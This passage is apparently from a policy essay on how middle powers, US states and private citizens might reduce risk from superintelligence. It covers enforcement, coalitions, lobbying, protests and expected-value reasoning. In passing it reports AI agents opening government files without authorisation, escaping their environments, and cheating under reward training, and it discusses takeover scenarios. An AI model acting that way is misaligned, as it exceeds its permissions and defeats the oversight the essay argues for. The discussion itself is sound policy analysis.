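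Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, which had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, the maximum would be about $12 billion.

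Four months is too short a time to show how the Commission will use its strongest powers. Models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Under the EU's rules for online platforms, the Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. This suggests that fines over AI models will also come slowly, though a recall order could come sooner.

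An EU recall would keep a dangerous model away from European customers, but the company could keep using it in its own laboratories and training its successor in Texas. The company could also leave the European market. Meta withheld a version of its Llama model from the EU in 2024 because it considered the rules unpredictable. A company will probably accept a few months of extra testing to keep its European customers, but it is much less likely to give up a race that it believes will decide who controls the world economy. The Trump administration has threatened tariffs in response to European technology rules.

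States would have more influence if they combined their markets. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU to admit only models that have passed agreed tests and independent audits. Such a group could plausibly make testing before release normal everywhere, since few companies would want to build a separate, less safe version for the remaining countries. To affect the models companies use internally, the group would need stronger measures, such as refusing to deal with any developer that kept inspectors out of its training runs.

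### Testing and public inquiry

Britain has gained influence through expertise. Its AI Security Institute has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to test their models. In April 2026 it evaluated Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*). Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said many other countries wanted to learn from the institute.

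Setting up an institute to test frontier models is one of the few options that a single middle power can carry out quickly and by itself. Britain's institute began with £100 million, a small sum compared with the cost of a frontier model. A government that knows what a new model can do has time to warn its banks and hospitals, and it gains an independent view of how close the danger is. But the institute's agreements with developers are voluntary, and it can't block a release. A company seriously harmed by its published findings could stop cooperating. A US president could also forbid American developers to share their models with any foreigner. Testing therefore reduces the risk mainly when a government with power over the developer acts on the results.

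Australia's parliament began an inquiry after an OpenAI agent opened government files. An inquiry can question officials and a company's local staff in public, and its findings can lead to new laws. However, no parliament can force an executive in another country to attend. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg declined to appear before lawmakers from nine countries, who questioned one of his colleagues instead. An inquiry takes only months and might persuade Australia to join a larger effort, but on its own it will hardly affect the pace of AI development in California.

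### A coalition against superintelligence

MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, starts with the United States and China. Another proposal would let middle powers begin without them. It uses the same system for verifying that nobody builds superintelligence, and adds a way to put pressure on countries that stay out:

1. Members stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and stop buying AI services from them.
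2. If a non-member goes on to more dangerous research, all members impose harsher penalties together, from targeted sanctions to complete economic isolation.
3. In extreme cases, members may treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea together produce nearly 30% of world output but have only about 9% of the population. The EU and India alone would pass both thresholds, with roughly 21% of output and 23% of the population. India's participation would therefore matter more than any other country's.

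The designers hope that each new member will make staying out less attractive. If one great power eventually joined, the other would be isolated from almost the whole world, so it would have a strong reason to join too.

The weakest step is keeping the coalition together before a great power joins. Washington could pressure members one at a time, offering one country better access to AI, threatening another's car exports and reminding a third that it relies on American defense. In an invented example, 20 countries each raise the coalition's chance of success by one percentage point, and each loses 1 unit to American retaliation. If the coalition fails, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which each country loses 100 units; if it succeeds, there is no catastrophe. Together the members lower the risk from 20% to 16%, which is worth 4 units to each. But a country that leaves saves 1 unit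 and gives up only 0.2, so each has a reason to leave even though all of them gain if they all stay.

The threshold helps at the start, because a country loses nothing by signing until enough others have joined. Once the sanctions begin, the agreement needs heavy penalties for leaving, worth at least 0.8 units in the example. It also needs leaders who think that even the best outcome of the race would end their country's independence. That belief is currently rare. Gideon Rachman argues in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent, and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

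Sanctions could also come too late. A government that expects superintelligence within two to five years, and expects it to bring total victory, might accept enormous economic losses in the meantime. The coalition would then have only force left. Britain and France have nuclear weapons, but a threat to use them against a research programme would be hard to believe. It would also be unclear which experiment would trigger a strike, and the coalition would have no intermediate option between doing nothing and nuclear war.

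The plan as a whole could change the odds more than anything else middle powers can do, and they have the economic means to carry it out. The main problems are the shortage of time and the lack of political will. Chatham House (2026), the British research institute, considers international coordination nearly impossible under present conditions and advises states to prepare for an AI crisis that could change this. A coalition could follow that advice by drafting its agreement now, so that governments have something to sign if public opinion suddenly shifts.

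### Buying a share

In 2025, Bostrom proposed a cooperative arrangement called open global investment. Private companies would build advanced AI under rules set by their host government, and people and governments everywhere could buy shares in them. Stronger corporate governance and protection against expropriation would reassure foreign owners. Bostrom considers the model very imperfect, but more practical than a joint international laboratory if time is short, because stock markets and company law already exist.

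Rich countries could buy shares in the leading AI companies without anyone's permission once those companies go public. Norway's sovereign wealth fund is worth about $2 trillion, and buying a tenth of OpenAI at its latest reported valuation would take about 7% of the fund. If AI then made the companies' owners very rich, Norwegians would share in the gains. A country with a stake in the leading project also has less reason to sabotage it. Poor countries could buy very little, so ownership could be spread across many countries and still be unequal.

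Owning shares in an AI project does not protect a state from a superintelligence that nobody controls. Defenders of shared ownership correctly reply that every plan for building superintelligence has this problem, but a halt would avoid it. Foreign money could also increase the danger by paying for more chips.

The other weakness is that the host government could turn hostile. Shareholders depend on its courts to enforce their rights, and it could tax away the profits, freeze the shares or take over the company. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. A host with a decisive strategic advantage would have even less to fear from angry investors. Global ownership therefore makes sense as insurance against being left out of a peaceful boom, but small shareholders would have almost no influence over whether the boom was peaceful.

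### Planning before the answer is known

The best of these options depends on who, if anyone, will control the first superintelligence. A Dutch government that expects the United States to control it should trade Dutch chipmaking machines for guaranteed access. If the government expects nobody to control it, it should refuse to supply the machines.

Canada has tried to prepare for several possibilities. On 26 March 2025 its Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation brought about 30 intelligence officials, researchers and company representatives together in Ottawa. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe the method. They combined five speeds of progress, two levels of human control and three numbers of leading developers into 30 possible futures, then chose five for the year 2030:

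- AI progress stalls, and governments mostly need to encourage its use and strengthen cyber defences.
- AI advances to just below human level, and countries must manage disruption without handing too many decisions to machines.
- Several powers control superintelligences and risk a very fast war.
- One power controls the only superintelligence and could rule the world.
- Nobody controls it.

The scenarios include controlled superintelligence because companies and governments are aiming for it, even though it is judged highly unlikely. The selection favours extreme futures that officials tend to neglect, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast. For countries in Canada's position, the most useful recommendation is to start building agreements that the great powers could join later if they won't cooperate now.

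Scenarios are of little use to governments that don't know when to act on them. Sarma and colleagues, whose text was mostly drafted by language models under the direction of human researchers, advise governments to tie each decision to the evidence relevant to it. For example, new AI abilities should prompt new security measures, while programmes for displaced workers can wait for signs of job losses. They also warn that annual reviews would be too slow if progress is fast. At METR's latest rate, the length of the tasks AI can complete would grow about tenfold between annual reviews.

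If their trigger of multi-week software projects means four work weeks, AI was two doublings short of it in November 2026 and would reach it about seven months later, in June 2027, when governments are due to meet at the next AI summit, in Geneva. Before then, a middle power could decide which exports it would suspend, which agreement it would sign, and which governments it would call first on the day an evaluator reported such a system.

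## What can a person without money or office do?

Most people will never decide which exports a government suspends or which model a company trains. They have a vote, a voice, some spare time and perhaps a little money. Savings of $10,000 would not pay for one H100 chip, and would buy about seven billionths of OpenAI at its latest reported valuation, if a shareholder would sell. Most people therefore lack the means to build superintelligent AI or buy control of a company developing it, and without public office they cannot order one to stop.

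Violence is wrong, and it also fails the tests. An attacker might kill a researcher or damage a building, but the work would continue at other sites and companies. Security would get tighter, and the public would come to associate concern about AI with murder. Even Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that no extreme, unethical act would save the world, and that desperate schemes usually do harm.

A private person can still vote, lobby, argue in public, protest lawfully, donate, or change career. Nearly everyone can do at least one of these. It is less clear whether these actions would work in time or noticeably change the odds of a good outcome.

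### What three states have done

California and New York passed laws on frontier developers in late 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and put the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states have about 20% of the country's people but 40% of its AI market, so their laws together come close to setting a national standard.

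The laws do not slow AI development. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the Illinois law, says its auditors will check only whether a company follows its own framework. A company could pass the audit and still release something risky. The largest fine is $3 million, or 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company that has the full set of duties. In September 2026 California added standards for AI auditors, but no developer has to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

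The laws may also start too late. New York's takes effect in January 2027, and the Illinois audits start a year later. If superintelligence is possible by 2028, the first audits may not matter much. So far the laws have probably improved the odds a little by making it harder for companies to hide a danger.

### Voters or lobbyists?

It is hard to say how much of this was due to public pressure, because in Illinois the leading companies wanted a law too. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which passed the state's House unanimously and its Senate with only five votes against. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* notes that on the day the House voted, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to fit all three states' rules. Large developers had asked for one federal law, and three similar state laws were the next best option.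 TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the compulsory audits, but lawmakers kept them.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated lower penalties and the $500 million threshold, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Both changes suited the industry, but a wish to match California would explain the threshold just as well.

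The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, ran for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future, a campaign fund backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent $8 million against him. It claimed in one advertisement that groups funded by the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried were backing Bores. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* found this claim inaccurate. Public First, a fund that favours stricter rules, spent $15 million for Bores, but he lost the primary in June. Anthropic provided part of Public First's money, so it was not a movement of ordinary citizens either.

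NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won in November, including Scott Wiener, the architect of California's 2025 law. Leading the Future had 41 winners out of 48, but it had backed many candidates in safe seats, so neither record is much evidence of influence.

Public pressure is clearest where the AI industry's political spending has stopped getting results. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two largest AI funding networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and then largely stopped. Only 5% of their direct spending went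 to contested general-election races. The Intercept attributes the retreat to the public's dislike of data centres and of AI itself.

Voters in 43 cities also chose to restrict data centres, against the industry's interests. But HR NEWS attributes the backlash more to electricity bills than to abstract fears about AI, and a developer turned away by one city can build near another.

### Public opinion and Congress

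Americans have favoured caution on AI for some time. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites a Gallup poll in which 80% of adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. By the midterms, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good.

It is less certain that these views decide votes. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice, while HR NEWS found that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues. These findings can both be true, because people readily agree that a listed issue matters but are much less likely to rank it first. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so some of the 56% may have been thinking about their electricity bills rather than AI.

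Supporting safety rules is also very different from supporting a ban. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories ranged from Susan Rice, a national security adviser to Barack Obama, to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, wrote in Persuasion in June 2026 that over 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada were calling for binding limits, up to a ban.

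Eleven months after the statement, Sanders and Casar proposed a bill with the same aim. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence broadly enough to include a system that merely matches people across a wide range of tasks. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The statement may have made such a proposal respectable, but incidents probably did more than the signatures. The Hugging Face incident and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic came between the statement and the bill. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties cited escaped AI agents that same month when they asked for faster action on other AI bills.

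The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control the House, and Casar has demanded that the new majority make AI a top priority (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). A bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate and a president willing to sign it. Geoffrey Hinton thinks Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams.

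A private person can get quicker results in state politics. A member of New York's Assembly represents about 130,000 people, while a member of the US House represents about 760,000, so a constituent's letter to an Assembly member competes with far fewer others.

### Marches and meetings

About 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind in February 2026. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* calls it the largest AI protest Britain had seen, though tiny compared with London's marches for other causes. Some marchers feared extinction, while others cared about jobs, art or democracy. They could agree on slowing down, but a coalition like this may find it harder to agree on a law. Another march in November, after a summer of alarming news, drew hundreds, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, but the protests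 are still not a mass movement.

Recruitment rose much faster than attendance. Weekly volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI, an international campaign for a pause, doubled to about 100 after the Hugging Face incident and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, according to a newspaper report reposted in Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. So a campaign may achieve little for years and then get hundreds of sign-ups in a week. The organisers who keep it going through the quiet years make it possible to use that surge.

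The same report describes a smaller group, Pull The Plug, which disrupts industry events. One member's outburst at a London conference received 153,000 likes on Instagram. Other AI campaigns reject these tactics. This kind of attention is also hard to turn into votes for a bill.

### Giving money or changing career

Small donors can hardly affect the big election funds. A gift of $1,000 would have been less than 0.002% of what Public First spent on the midterms, and Bores lost even with Public First's largest sums behind him. The same gift matters more to a small organisation, but outsiders struggle to judge which small organisations are good. MIRI admitted during its 2025 fundraiser that it could not offer them a useful comparison for its future projects, because it planned to try things it had never done.

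A person can do more through a career than through a donation. Wisor's job gave him a chance to influence the text of a law. States also need staff to carry out their new laws, for instance in the office that New York is setting up inside its Department of Financial Services. Technical research is harder to enter, and a doctorate begun now might not be finished until 2031 or later. That is too late if the fast forecasts are right, so someone who believes them would do better with work they can start within months. MIRI, which spent most of its history on technical research, said in a 2024 strategy update that it would probably prioritize policy and communications from then on.

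The difference a person makes by taking a job also depends on who would have done it otherwise. If the next candidate would have done 90% as well, the person adds only a tenth of what the job achieves. For this reason, groups that cannot fill their vacancies are a better choice than famous ones with hundreds of applicants.

### How much one person might add

Suppose that 100,000 people together cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Each person's equal share of that reduction is 0.001 ÷ 100,000, or one in a hundred million. With 8.3 billion people alive, each participant saves about 83 lives in expectation. If each gave 100 hours, that would be nearly one life an hour. The most cost-effective health charities need roughly $5,000 to save a life, so a donor would have to give more than $400,000 to save as many lives.

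This result is suspiciously flattering. The 0.1 points are invented, and nobody has measured how any campaign has changed the risk of extinction. If the true figure were a thousand times smaller, the share would be 0.083 lives, about what a $400 donation achieves. That would no longer be extraordinary, but it would still be worth an evening or two.

Later campaigners may also achieve less than earlier ones, because the first may persuade the politicians who are easiest to persuade. If the total effect grew with the square root of the number of people, the last person to join would add only half of an equal share, or about 42 lives.

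A law that fails by one vote has no legal effect, so a campaign may also need a minimum number of people to succeed. This matters less if nobody knows what that number is. Suppose it is equally likely to be any number from one to 200,000, and that success cuts the risk by 0.2 percentage points. Each extra person then has a 1 in 200,000 chance of being the one who makes the campaign succeed, so the expected cut in risk per person is again one in a hundred million. But if the campaign certainly needs a million people and has 100,000, one more adds nothing unless they bring in others.

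The effect could even be negative. A campaign might turn AI safety into one party's cause, leading the other to oppose it on principle. Warnings about the power of superintelligence might convince a government that it has to be the first to build it. If a campaign has a 55% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 points and a 45% chance of raising it by as much, its expected benefit falls by nine-tenths, to about eight lives per person, and at 50% each the expected benefit is zero. It is therefore worth spending some of the 100 hours on choosing what to campaign for.

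### Acting when the odds look poor

Someone who thinks humanity is almost certainly doomed may see no point in trying, because even doubling a near-zero chance of survival leaves it near zero. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky proposed, only half in jest, that such people should aim to help humanity "die with dignity". He measured dignity by the change in humanity's log-odds of survival.

The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Each doubling of the odds counts as one bit. Raising the chance from 1% to 2% moves the odds from 1:99 to 2:98, which is slightly more than a doubling, or about 1.01 bits. The table shows how much exactly one bit raises the chance of survival from different starting points.

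| Chance of survival before | Chance after gaining one bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |

For any given starting probability, bits and percentage points rank actions in the same order, but scoring in bits changes how an achievement feels. The 0.1 percentage points in the earlier example are worth about 0.14 bits to someone who starts at 1%, and about 1/24 as much to someone who starts at 50%, so a pessimist can take pride in progress that looks negligible in percentage points.

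Yudkowsky rejects fatalism because he thinks an effort can be worth making even if it will probably fail. He advises people to keep working from what they believe is true, without panicking, lying to keep spirits up, or backing a plan only because everyone is doomed if it fails. People who allow themselves one comforting assumption tend to make more. If three independent assumptions each have a 20% chance of being true, all three hold less than 1% of the time, and a plan that relies on all of them is useless otherwise. If something unexpectedly goes well, the people who stayed realistic will be in the best position to use it.

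Many readers objected more to the attitude than to the reasoning about odds. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepts for the sake of argument that doom is very likely and that people should maximise the log-odds of survival, but finds the talk of dignity depressing and demotivating. In card games, "outs" are the cards that could still win a losing hand. The disagreement may be a matter of temperament, since people differ in what motivates them.

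Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, disputed the odds in 2023, putting the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the field of AI safety hardly grew and nobody had a brilliant new idea. He called this "success without dignity". In his scenario, AI systems of roughly human ability are fairly easy to align, perhaps with simple measures such as training some AIs to report the faults of others. Aligned systems then outnumber misaligned ones, and help people find a lasting solution or demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments impose strict standards.

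Karnofsky expects society to handle AI badly but thinks it may survive anyway. Flawed precautions can still prevent some harm. On this view, fatalists are wrong about the facts, because humanity's chances are in the range where extra effort does the most good. He also recommends a wider range of work than people who are waiting for a miracle do, including security, standards, monitoring, clear communication and building a good reputation with regulators, none of which requires genius.

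Events since then have been mixed. Karnofsky was reassured that models in 2023 learned mostly from text, with very little training by reward. Developers now use much more of it, and one result is the cheating that Christiano describes. More encouragingly, politicians responded when the Hugging Face incident publicly demonstrated the danger, though they have not yet set strict standards.

A person who cannot decide between the two views has good reason to act. If they give equal weight to a 1% and a 50% chance of survival, and their efforts would add the same number of bits to the log-odds of survival in either case, about 96% of the expected benefit comes from the case where the odds are even. They can act on the possibility that the odds are even without assuming that they are, which would be the kind of comforting assumption Yudkowsky warns against.

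Wisor's next goal is to have outside evaluators judge a model's risks and whether it is ready for release. Someone who shares Karnofsky's view can ask a state legislator for this as one more imperfect layer of protection, and someone who shares Yudkowsky's can ask for it so that a person with authority is watching if a warning sign appears while there is still time to act.
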